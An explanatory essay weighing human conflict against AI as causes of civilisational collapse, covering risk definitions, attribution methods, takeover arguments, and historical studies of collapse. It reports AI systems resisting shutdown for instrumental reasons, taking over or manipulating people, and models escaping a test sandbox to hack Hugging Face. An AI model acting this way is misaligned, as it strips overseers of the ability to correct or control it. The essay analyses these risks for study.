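# Human Conflict and Artificial Intelligence as Causes of Civilisational Collapse

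## What it means to say that humans or AI caused a collapse

Civilisational collapse is a rapid, lasting and worldwide loss of population, government and economic capacity, which some people survive. Individual societies have collapsed many times, but no collapse has yet been worldwide. People could cause a worldwide collapse through war, political breakdown, nuclear weapons or damage to the environment. Many researchers now think artificial intelligence (AI) could also cause one, either by itself or by making human conflict more dangerous.

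Experts who compare these dangers reach very different answers. Some disagree about facts, such as how capable AI systems will become, while others are answering different questions without noticing. The comparison has no single answer until someone fixes an outcome, a time horizon and a rule for assigning causes. The danger most likely to kill a tenth of humanity may not be the one most likely to kill everyone. A danger that depends on machines nobody has built yet adds little risk over a few years but may add a great deal over a century. A nuclear war that starts after a faulty computer warning has both a human cause and a machine cause, so how it is classified depends on the rule for assigning causes.

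### Collapse, catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, and extinction is the death of every human being. Existential risk is a wider term that covers any risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, adds that the ruin must be total and irreversible, but also finds that schools of researchers differ over the key terms.

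These outcomes overlap but are not the same. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but civilisation would not have collapsed if governments and trade survived. A collapse would be an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovered, even with millions of people still alive, but not if people rebuilt within a few centuries. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also be an existential catastrophe, though it might leave the economy running.

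Researchers also disagree on how large a "large share" is. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, counted 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss as a global catastrophe, but not 10,000 deaths. Ten million people are just over 0.1 per cent of the world's current population. Forecasting studies often use much higher thresholds, which vary from study to study.

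Where the bar stands can decide which danger comes out on top. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. One item was superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human being. Some of the median answers were:

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
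|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The respondents' median estimate for war is almost ten times their estimate for AI at a million deaths and six times at a billion, but slightly lower at extinction. They seem to have thought of AI as close to all or nothing, since their median for AI is the same at extinction as at a billion deaths. These numbers are not very reliable, because the survey was informal and Sandberg and Bostrom left out non-responses, some of which may have meant zero. The one-point gap between war and AI at extinction is therefore too small to support a conclusion. Still, the same respondents put war far ahead of AI or about level with it depending on the number of deaths in the question, and most collapses would fall somewhere between a billion deaths and extinction,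 where war's lead disappears.

A change of time horizon can matter as much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people sceptical of danger from AI and people concerned about it. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 stayed roughly 20 percentage points apart. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms (major declines in population, very low self-reported well-being, or extinction), the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Because the period and the outcome changed together, it is unclear from these figures which change brought the groups closer.

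Public debate often leaves unclear which outcome AI might cause. People who work on AI like to state their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes the worst kind of catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, so two people who both say 10% may disagree about the risk of extinction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, was more careful in remarks that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes. Christiano expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of making its aims match what its developers intend. If that happens, Christiano wrote, "most people could die". Christiano treats the loss of control as the cause and mass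 death as a possible result.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Much of the current debate concerns large language models, which are networks of numerical settings called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network predicts well how passages of text continue, and further training then rewards useful answers. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line and cannot fully predict it. The finished model can answer questions, write computer code and give advice. When connected to other software, it can also send messages, run programs and make payments. The same model might brief a general, help a criminal or manage part of a power grid, so "AI caused it" can describe very different events.

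Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with the help of AI, such as an attack with a pathogen that the attackers could not have made without it. An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that fails or behaves unexpectedly while people could still correct it or switch it off. A war would count as an accident if it began because an AI system misidentified a satellite launch as a missile attack and officers believed the warning. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that its operators cannot stop from pursuing aims they did not intend.

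*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for loss of control. An AI system must be capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and operate where it has the opportunity. People supply the opportunity when they connect a system to energy grids, financial systems or cloud computing and give it permission to act. Even the scenario in which AI is most clearly the cause therefore involves human decisions. The report also describes a passive form of loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. This has more in common with bad delegation than with a machine takeover, because it can happen without an AI resisting anyone.

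Lawmakers adopted the term "loss of control" before researchers had agreed on its meaning. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report loss of control as a safety incident, and a European Union code of practice treats it as a systemic risk. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The European code refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that, on the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions qualifies. A count of loss-of-control incidents could therefore mix trivial events with grave ones.

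The categories also overlap. Someone might deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from safety engineering that looks for danger in the interactions between people, machines and organisations as well as in broken parts. On this account, a system can become dangerous even when every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to. For example, two automated defence systems could each react as designed to the other's movements and push their owners towards war, and an investigator would find no faulty component.

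### One hundred invented collapses

To illustrate the problem of counting, suppose that someone could list 100 equally likely ways for civilisation to collapse. The numbers are made up and are not estimates.

- 40 are wars in which AI plays no part.
- 25 are wars that would not have happened without an AI error.
- 20 are attacks by people who needed AI to carry them out.
- 15 are cases of loss of control.

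A cause here is anything without which the event would not have happened. By this definition, human conflict or attack causes 40 + 25 + 20 = 85 of the collapses, and AI causes 25 + 20 + 15 = 60. These add up to 145 because 45 collapses have both causes and are counted twice.

Epidemiologists meet this result all the time. Their usual measure is the population attributable fraction, the share of a population's disease risk that would disappear if exposed people had only the risk of unexposed people:

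attributable fraction = (overall risk − risk without the exposure) ÷ overall risk

In the example, 40 of the 100 collapses would still happen without AI, so AI's fraction is (100 − 40) ÷ 100, or 60%. Without human conflict or attack, 15 would still happen, so the fraction for human conflict or attack is 85%. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains why such fractions usually add up to more than 100%. A heart attack may depend on both high blood pressure and high cholesterol, so that removing either would have prevented it. Under the rule of joint causation, the case counts in full towards both fractions, and blaming only one factor is often arbitrary.

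People who want the shares to add up to 100 have to decide what to do with the 45 shared cases:

| Treatment of the 45 shared cases | Human conflict or attack | AI | Both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count them in full for each cause | 85 | 60 | – | 145 |
| Give them all to humans | 85 | 15 | – | 100 |
| Give them all to AI | 40 | 60 | – | 100 |
| Split each one in half | 62.5 | 37.5 | – | 100 |
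| Keep them as a separate group | 40 | 15 | 45 | 100 |

Two people who agree about every fact in the example can still disagree about which cause leads. One who sees AI as a tool in human hands will attribute the shared cases to humans, which puts human conflict ahead by 85 to 15. If the other asks what AI adds to the dangers that existed before it, they will attribute those cases to AI, which then leads by 60 to 40.

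Putting the shared cases in a separate group loses the least information. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does something similar in medicine, giving combinations of causes weights that sum to exactly 100%. Splitting the shared cases in half has no better basis than splitting them in thirds. Liu and colleagues write existential risk as a product: hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness in human systems that lets it do damage, and exposure is how much the two come into contact. If any of the three were zero, the risk would be zero. So we can't assign a percentage of the risk to the hazard alone, just as we can't assign a percentage of a rectangle's area to its width.

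### Why "humans cause everything" does not help

People build AI systems, sell them and decide where to use them. By the rule of joint causation, the 15 cases of loss of control therefore also have a human cause, and the human total rises from 85 to 100. But this doesn't help anyone choose what to prevent. Levine gives a medical equivalent. If one treated being over 15 years old as a risk factor for breast cancer, one could report an attributable fraction of 100% and learn nothing about the disease. A broad enough definition makes any cause look all-important. Likewise, if "AI" covered every computer in a missile-warning system, many nuclear wars would count as AI disasters.

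Levine's remedy is to ask which intervention is available. Better eating habits and liposuction would both reduce obesity but would not prevent the same number of deaths. Similarly, no government can remove "AI" or "human conflict" as a whole from the list of 100. Keeping AI out of nuclear command might prevent many of the 25 wars that begin with an AI error but would do little about the 20 attacks. Stronger safeguards against dangerous requests might stop some of the attacks. Alignment research mainly targets the 15 cases of loss of control. Diplomacy and arms control could prevent some of the 40 wars without AI and, by making crises rarer, some of the 25 as well.

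The example also leaves out any collapse that AI would avert. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI-enhanced surveillance could unsettle nuclear deterrence by exposing weapons that had been safe from attack, but that it could also help stop someone from engineering a pandemic. Without AI to prevent such disasters, the world might suffer more than 40 collapses. *Unraveling Causality*, a guide to methods in epidemiology, distinguishes models that trace the effects of a given cause from models that trace the causes of a given effect. "What brought civilisation down?" is a question about the causes of an effect, but a government deciding whether to put AI into its warning systems needs to know the good and bad effects of that decision.

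Nobody has observed a worldwide collapse, so all the evidence is indirect. It includes theoretical arguments, the record of past wars and collapses, physical models of the damage each threat could do, and forecasts. Evidence on whether automation makes human failures worse comes from experiments on political division and on delegation to machines, simulated crises in which AI takes the place of leaders, and close calls in real systems.

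## The theoretical arguments for ranking one danger above the other

Researchers who rank AI above human conflict argue that an AI system with the wrong goals could keep responding to people's attempts to stop it, while a war eventually ends. Those who rank human conflict higher reply that the weapons and motives for war already exist and that AI does most of its harm through the people and institutions that use it. A third group thinks it is a mistake to choose between the two, because each danger increases the other.

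### Why AI might be the larger danger

The case for AI owes most to three books: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They differ a great deal in confidence, but the argument they share has roughly five premises:

1. Developers will build superintelligent AI.
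2. That AI will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Its goals will conflict with human survival or human control.
4. It will be able to defeat the people who try to stop it.
5. People who fail to control it will get no second chance.

Here, a system pursues a goal if it selects actions according to how well they bring about some result. It doesn't need feelings or consciousness to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. AI companies also deliberately train systems to behave this way, because customers will pay for a system that can finish a long task.

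In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) traces the case for expecting a superintelligent system to have bad goals to two theses of Bostrom's. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would still have reason to preserve themselves and remove obstacles. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligent system that aims to make as many paperclips as possible would have reason to kill people, because they might switch it off and because it could turn the atoms in their bodies into paperclips.

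The orthogonality thesis shows only that dangerous goals are possible. To argue that they are likely, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further claim about training. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of their book, they claim that whatever values developers try to instil will be distorted beyond recognition, and that keeping people alive will not be the most efficient way to achieve the resulting goals. AI researchers disagree most sharply about this premise because it concerns how future training methods will turn out.

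The system might not need to be much cleverer than a person. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI with only human-level ability could come to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources, because its operators could run so many copies of it.

A hostile AI would differ from most other dangers in having agency. After a nuclear war, the soot and fallout do not react to what survivors do. Human enemies do react, but they tire, run short of money and can settle for less than total victory. A hostile AI might have a lasting reason to go after survivors, because they could one day switch it off or build a rival. It could also change its methods when a defence worked. These considerations help to explain why Ord estimates the existential risk from AI to be about a hundred times that from nuclear war.

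The argument from agency, however, is strongest for extinction and less useful for ranking causes of collapse. A collapse leaves survivors, and the better an AI is at finding them, the more likely it is to cause extinction instead. Someone could accept every premise of the argument and still expect war to cause collapse more often than AI.

### No second chance

The claim that people would get only one attempt at building artificial superintelligence (ASI) matters most in a comparison with war. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares building ASI to launching a space probe. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. NASA's engineers had planned for errors, but this one left the lander unable to receive a correction. An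 AI system that stopped its operators from changing it would likewise leave them unable to correct its errors.

Yudkowsky argues that tests on weaker AI systems give only limited evidence of whether a stronger one can be trusted, because a system that cannot overpower anyone is in a different situation from one that can.

Yudkowsky grants that war can leave just as little chance to correct mistakes. France spent years building the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortresses, and its generals expected a German advance through the Ardennes to take at least three days and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops. They were wrong, and France fell in 1940 before they could correct the plan. Yet most French people survived, and allies outside the country helped to free it four years later. A worldwide nuclear war would leave no such outside help, so the governments involved could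 also be unable to recover. In the AI case, there would also be an opponent that might prevent recovery afterwards.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 60% each, it is about 8%. Two people who both think every premise is more likely than not can therefore give the conclusion very different probabilities. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction upward of 90% if governments do not act soon and aggressively. To reach that figure from this argument alone, they would need to give each premise about a 98% chance. The book's reviewer in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, doubts that anyone can be so sure, and lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually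 win, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### Why human conflict might be the larger danger

One argument for ranking human conflict as the greater danger is that a nuclear war requires no new invention, while much would still have to happen before an AI could destroy civilisation on its own. Governments already own roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and they have fought over territory, security and prestige throughout recorded history.

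*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it, or altering the environment, and that AI does none of these at present. AI also relies on people for electricity, raw materials, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. To do without them, it would need a fully automated supply chain from mines to chip factories. Building that chain would take a long time, and people could intervene at each step.

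The comparison with past extinctions is the weaker part of this case, since a new kind of agent need not kill in the old ways. Dependence is a better argument because it rests on something specific that the AI would lack. But dependence protects people only from a system that plans ahead competently, not from one that wrecks its own supply chain by mistake or one that keeps some people working and takes control from the rest.

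Richards and colleagues accept that AI could be involved in millions of deaths, for instance if a government built it into an autonomous nuclear strike system. They think a flawed AI of limited intelligence is more likely to cause such a disaster than a highly intelligent one. In that case, the danger comes from the weapons and from the people who connected a poor system to them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that a loss of control requires capability to turn into power and the system then to use that power against people. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capability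 from turning into power, so they focus on giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus instead on limiting its power, with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and a rule that each system gets only the access it needs.

They also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off long before anyone let a similar system run a factory.

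Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because research may yet show that the true risk is zero. They do not mean that nuclear war is more likely. On their view, misalignment resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either 0% or 100%, and better measurements could settle which. A 10% chance of nuclear war over a decade, by contrast, reflects events that nobody can foresee, so more observation would do little to resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about misalignment than about people and organisations who use AI for their own ends and so amplify society's existing instabilities.

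Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis. This limits how far the essay can settle the comparison with war, since it omits the cases where the two dangers overlap most directly, such as an AI system that advises officers during a nuclear alert.

### How each side answers the other

Cold Takes answers the objection that AI has no body by imagining a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. We would worry about them even though they could not touch us, because they could steal money, hire workers and deceive officials. Richards and colleagues suggest that an AI might manipulate people into acting for it, and they propose training the public and improving defensive software, much as companies do against fraudulent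 emails. These measures are sensible against today's methods, but nobody knows how well they would work against much better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts AI development, rejects setting speculative risks apart and giving them lower priority. A simple calculation supports this objection. If there is a 10% chance that misalignment is a real danger, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is 5%. For anyone deciding what to do today, that is no smaller than a 5% risk of nuclear war. Setting speculative risks apart does not show which danger is larger, though it does show where research would be most useful, since research could move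 the 10% figure towards zero or towards certainty.

Richards and colleagues also compare worry about superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero would justify almost any sacrifice. This is a fair criticism of someone who relies on a tiny probability. It does not apply to MIRI, which puts the probability above 90%, so the dispute with MIRI is about whether that estimate is right.

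The two sides partly agree about whether people could learn from failure. Paul Christiano has objected that researchers will learn a great deal about alignment from experiments and from mistakes that kill nobody. Yudkowsky does not deny that they will learn something. The question is whether they will learn enough before they build a system that could kill everyone. They could learn a good deal and still not enough, as France did from the First World War before the Second.

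Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that an AI attempting a takeover would be making its own first attempt, which might fail if first attempts usually do. This weakens the inference from "we have one chance" to "we will probably lose". The objection is less reassuring over a longer period, since defeating one system would not necessarily stop someone from building another.

### What changed in 2026

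The events of 2026 bear on only some of these premises. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. As a test, the company had been using two of its models, one of them unreleased, to carry out complex cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but they got out and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models.

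This strengthens the premise that AI systems can carry out long plans and defeat barriers that skilled people have built. It also weakens the argument that organisations will catch bad behaviour while a system is still doing minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's risks to come mainly from its use rather than its development, but one of these models had not yet been released to anyone. Richards and colleagues described models as easily fooled and prone to basic logical errors, which was reasonable in 2023 but does not describe the best systems well now.

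Klare concludes that a superintelligent AI would pursue its own interests with no loyalty to its creators. The incident does not establish this. OpenAI had told the models to attack computer systems, so the attacks were part of the task, even if the escape was not. People also found the failure and studied it, which is the kind of learning that Christiano expects. The models still ran on hardware that people own, power and repair, so the incident does not refute the argument from dependence.

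The premise that society adopts AI slowly has held up for jobs but looks weaker for misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan note that US economic growth has been average and unemployment is below 5%. But they stress that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence in computer security. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly protected, while models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. These conditions make AI more dangerous but not more autonomous, so they add to the cases in which people and AI jointly cause the harm.

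### Slow routes to catastrophe

Most of the arguments so far concern a single disastrous event. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive pathway and also describes an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society's ability to recover until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. These are familiar harms, such as manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights, and none of them needs to threaten civilisation on its own.

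In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2035, fake videos and targeted propaganda have already divided the public, and trading algorithms have made markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, but governments cannot cooperate because each has a crisis at home and few people trust official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. AI contributes at almost every step, but human attackers and armies do much of the damage, so both AI and human conflict cause the collapse.

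Past societies have collapsed without ending civilisation everywhere, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted trade and daily life worldwide. Connections also let unaffected regions send food, money and expertise, however, so the scenario requires a shock that disables most potential helpers at once. Kasirzadeh sees no reason to think the accumulative pathway less likely than the decisive one, but acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs support from computer simulations. It is coherent but does not yet come with an estimate of its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor take accumulating harms of this kind very seriously but doubt that they would be existential.

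Gradual change could also end badly, without any shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If AI did most of this work, voters and workers would lose their bargaining power, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

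Rivalry between countries speeds up this process. A government that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that relies on AI, so each has a reason to hand over more control than it would like. Human conflict can therefore lead to a loss of control without a war. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which the economy booms while people lose the power to direct it, and an extreme one in which people cannot afford food, land or energy. Both could be existential catastrophes, but only the second resembles a collapse.

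Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both theories describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out strikes, bans, political movements and other resistance that could slow or reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Neither side has evidence showing which force would be stronger.

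Jedlička's criticism offers only limited reassurance, because resistance can turn violent. People act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of superintelligence. For example, a government might attack a rival's data centres for fear of what they will soon produce. AI would be a cause of that war even if the feared system never worked. An article in Lawfare notes that AI's threat to nuclear deterrence counts as neither misuse nor accident. A state might feel pressure to fire its hidden missiles early if it merely believed that AI could find them.

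### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines which features of the world would let a new technology of any kind destroy civilisation. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes partly to luck. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large facilities. If they could have been made from sand and a microwave oven, no government could have stopped everyone who wanted to destroy a city.

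The hypothesis says that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No world authority can reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate.
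- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

The vulnerability can take several forms. One is a weapon so easy to make that a few destructive people could cause a disaster. Another is a military technology that gives the advantage to whichever power strikes first, so that even leaders who want peace are tempted to attack. A third resembles climate change, in which millions of people each do a little harm and nobody has enough reason to stop. A fourth is an invention with a hidden danger that nobody meant to release. AI could be a black ball of this fourth kind if developers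 lost control of it, or it could help people find and use black balls in biology or computer security. In each form, the disaster depends both on what the technology allows and on how people govern themselves.

Bostrom's main remedies, much stronger policing and global government, could themselves lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add a practical objection to controlling AI as governments control nuclear weapons: AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that inspectors can track. They would spend more on resilience, such as repairing weak software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Resilience works well against attacks that leave time to respond but helps much less against a weapon that could devastate civilisation in a single use.

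### War as a risk factor

Under Ord's concept of a risk factor, human conflict can be partly responsible for an AI catastrophe. *The Precipice* defines a risk factor as anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. The idea comes from public health, where smoking is a risk factor for many fatal diseases. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which could lead governments to build more dangerous weapons, take less care over AI safety and stop cooperating.

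Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century, and that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8% if the war happens and 3% if it does not.

| Future | Chance of this future | Chance of AI catastrophe in it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 20% | 8% | 1.6 points |
| No great-power war | 80% | 3% | 2.4 points |
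| Total | 100% | – | 4.0 points |

If diplomats could rule out the war, the AI risk would fall from 4% to 3%, so war accounts for one percentage point, or a quarter of the AI risk. The figure in the first row is higher, at 1.6 points, because it includes some wartime AI catastrophes that would have happened even without the war.

On the same numbers, better alignment that halved the AI risk in both futures would remove two percentage points of risk, twice as much as ending great-power war would. But war could also cause a collapse without AI playing a part. If one great-power war in four did so, that would add 20% × 25%, or five points. Ending such wars would then remove about six points, while alignment would still remove two. Which policy removes more risk therefore depends heavily on how often wars cause collapse, which this method cannot estimate.

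The calculation also assumes that war causes the whole rise in AI risk from 3% to 8%. Some of that rise might come from rivalry, which could cause both war and careless AI development. A treaty that stopped the fighting but not the rivalry would then remove less than a percentage point of risk. A race to build AI may also make war more likely.

### If AI makes other dangers smaller

AI might also be the opposite of a risk factor, which Ord calls a security factor. Richards and colleagues expect it to play an important part in clean power and limiting climate change. Narayanan and Kapoor point to systems that find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and to better screening for dangerous genetic sequences, which could help prevent an engineered pandemic.

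The argument that AI could prevent wars is more speculative. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war damages both sides, so both would usually gain from a settlement that avoided it. Settlements can fail when each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. They can also fail when neither side can trust the other to keep a promise once the balance of power shifts. AI that analysed satellite images or monitored a treaty might reduce the problem of private information. But a rapid lead in AI could make the problem of trust much worse, because a country about to fall behind would have a reason to fight while it still could.

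*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that an aligned superintelligence could solve some of humanity's coming challenges but not all of them. Some would arrive before it could help, and too fast for existing institutions to handle. AI's protective effects therefore depend partly on the order in which its abilities appear.

Any reduction in the risk from war also has to outweigh the danger that AI adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a world without advanced AI has a 20% chance of great-power war and an overall 5% risk of collapse from such a war, and that AI halves both. The risk of collapse from war falls to 2.5%. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 8% in war and 3% in peace, its overall risk is 10% × 8% + 90% × 3%, or 3.5%. If the two outcomes never coincide, the total is 6%, so AI has made the world slightly more dangerous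 despite halving the chance of war. If an AI catastrophe were half as likely in both war and peace, the total would be 4.25%, and AI would have made the world safer.

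## What past collapses and the record of war show

Historians, archaeologists and statisticians have studied hundreds of fallen states and two centuries of wars. Their evidence bears on two questions that theoretical arguments cannot settle: how often conflict brings societies down and how large wars can become. It does not include a worldwide collapse.

### Why states fall

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers and specialists. Each addition takes resources to maintain, and later ones tend to bring in less. A kingdom's first hundred tax collectors may raise many times their wages, but the fifth hundred may add much less revenue because they spend much of their time supervising one another. Eventually the state has little to spare for an emergency, and a bad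 harvest or invasion it would once have survived breaks it apart.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turned this idea into an equation and fitted it to the territory of 14 empires:

rate of change of territory = r × territory × (1 − e^(αt))

Here t is the number of years since the empire's peak (negative before it), r sets how fast the empire expands early on, and α is the yearly growth rate of the burden of running it. The empire grows while the bracket is positive, then shrinks after the peak, when the burden outweighs the gains. The best fit for Britain puts α at about 7%, so the burden doubles roughly every ten years. Roman and colleagues checked this against the number of British colonial officers overseas, which grew by 5–7% a year, from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

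The curve's good fit is weak support for Tainter, because all 14 empires rose and fell, and a curve with three adjustable settings can follow most single humps. Roman and colleagues also removed sudden drops from the data because they thought these were an effect of how historians record dates. One was Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, but Brazil did become independent in 1822. The equation has no term for enemies and the burden grows with time alone, so Nazi Germany would shrink after its peak even without the Allied armies. An empire can also end without a collapse. Britain lost nearly all its overseas territory but kept its government, economy and population.

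Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at Cambridge University, gives inequality the central role. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) calls a society a "Goliath" if it is made up of several hierarchies that people maintain by force, such as master over slave and ruler over subject. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp says Goliaths arise where people depend on a resource that is easy to see, steal and store, where a small group can monopolise the best weapons, and where the land is hard to leave. Grain is such a resource, but the bananas, yams and taro of Papua New Guinea don't keep. Farmers there never formed a state, although they started about as early as farmers in Egypt.

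*The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), a detailed summary of the book, describes a path to collapse. Wealth buys power, which the wealthy use to extract more wealth. Corruption spreads, trust declines, and the elite fight over a limited number of top positions. The weakened state then falls to the next large shock, whether a drought or an invasion.

Kemp's evidence is largely a pattern across many cases, in which settlements began fairly equal, became unequal, and then broke up or emptied. But most large pre-modern states were also very unequal during their best centuries, so a stronger test would compare equal and unequal societies that suffered similar shocks. Jehn cites studies by the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who came closer to this test and found that societies with wider political participation tended to adapt better to disasters.

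Kemp also argues that collapse often left ordinary people better off, since it freed them from taxes and slavery, and points to taller, healthier skeletons from afterwards. A reader's comment under Jehn's summary quotes a historian of Rome who doubts that height proves this. Dense towns and long-distance trade spread disease under the empire, which could have stunted people even while their diets improved.

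### Whether states grow fragile with age

Tainter's costs and Kemp's inequality both build up over time, so older states should be easier to topple. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) tested this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. If states do not age, a 200-year-old state is no more likely to end next year than a 20-year-old one. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) gives the samples as 324 pre-modern states from one database and 291 from another, called Seshat. In both, the risk of ending rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off.

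The levelling off does not necessarily mean that old states stop weakening. If some states are frail from the start, most of those will be gone after two centuries, and the sturdier survivors will keep the average risk down. The rise in risk is harder to explain away, but an earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found that risk did not increase with age among 42 empires. Kemp, who worked on the newer study, attributes the difference to Arbesman's smaller sample, which stops at 600 CE.

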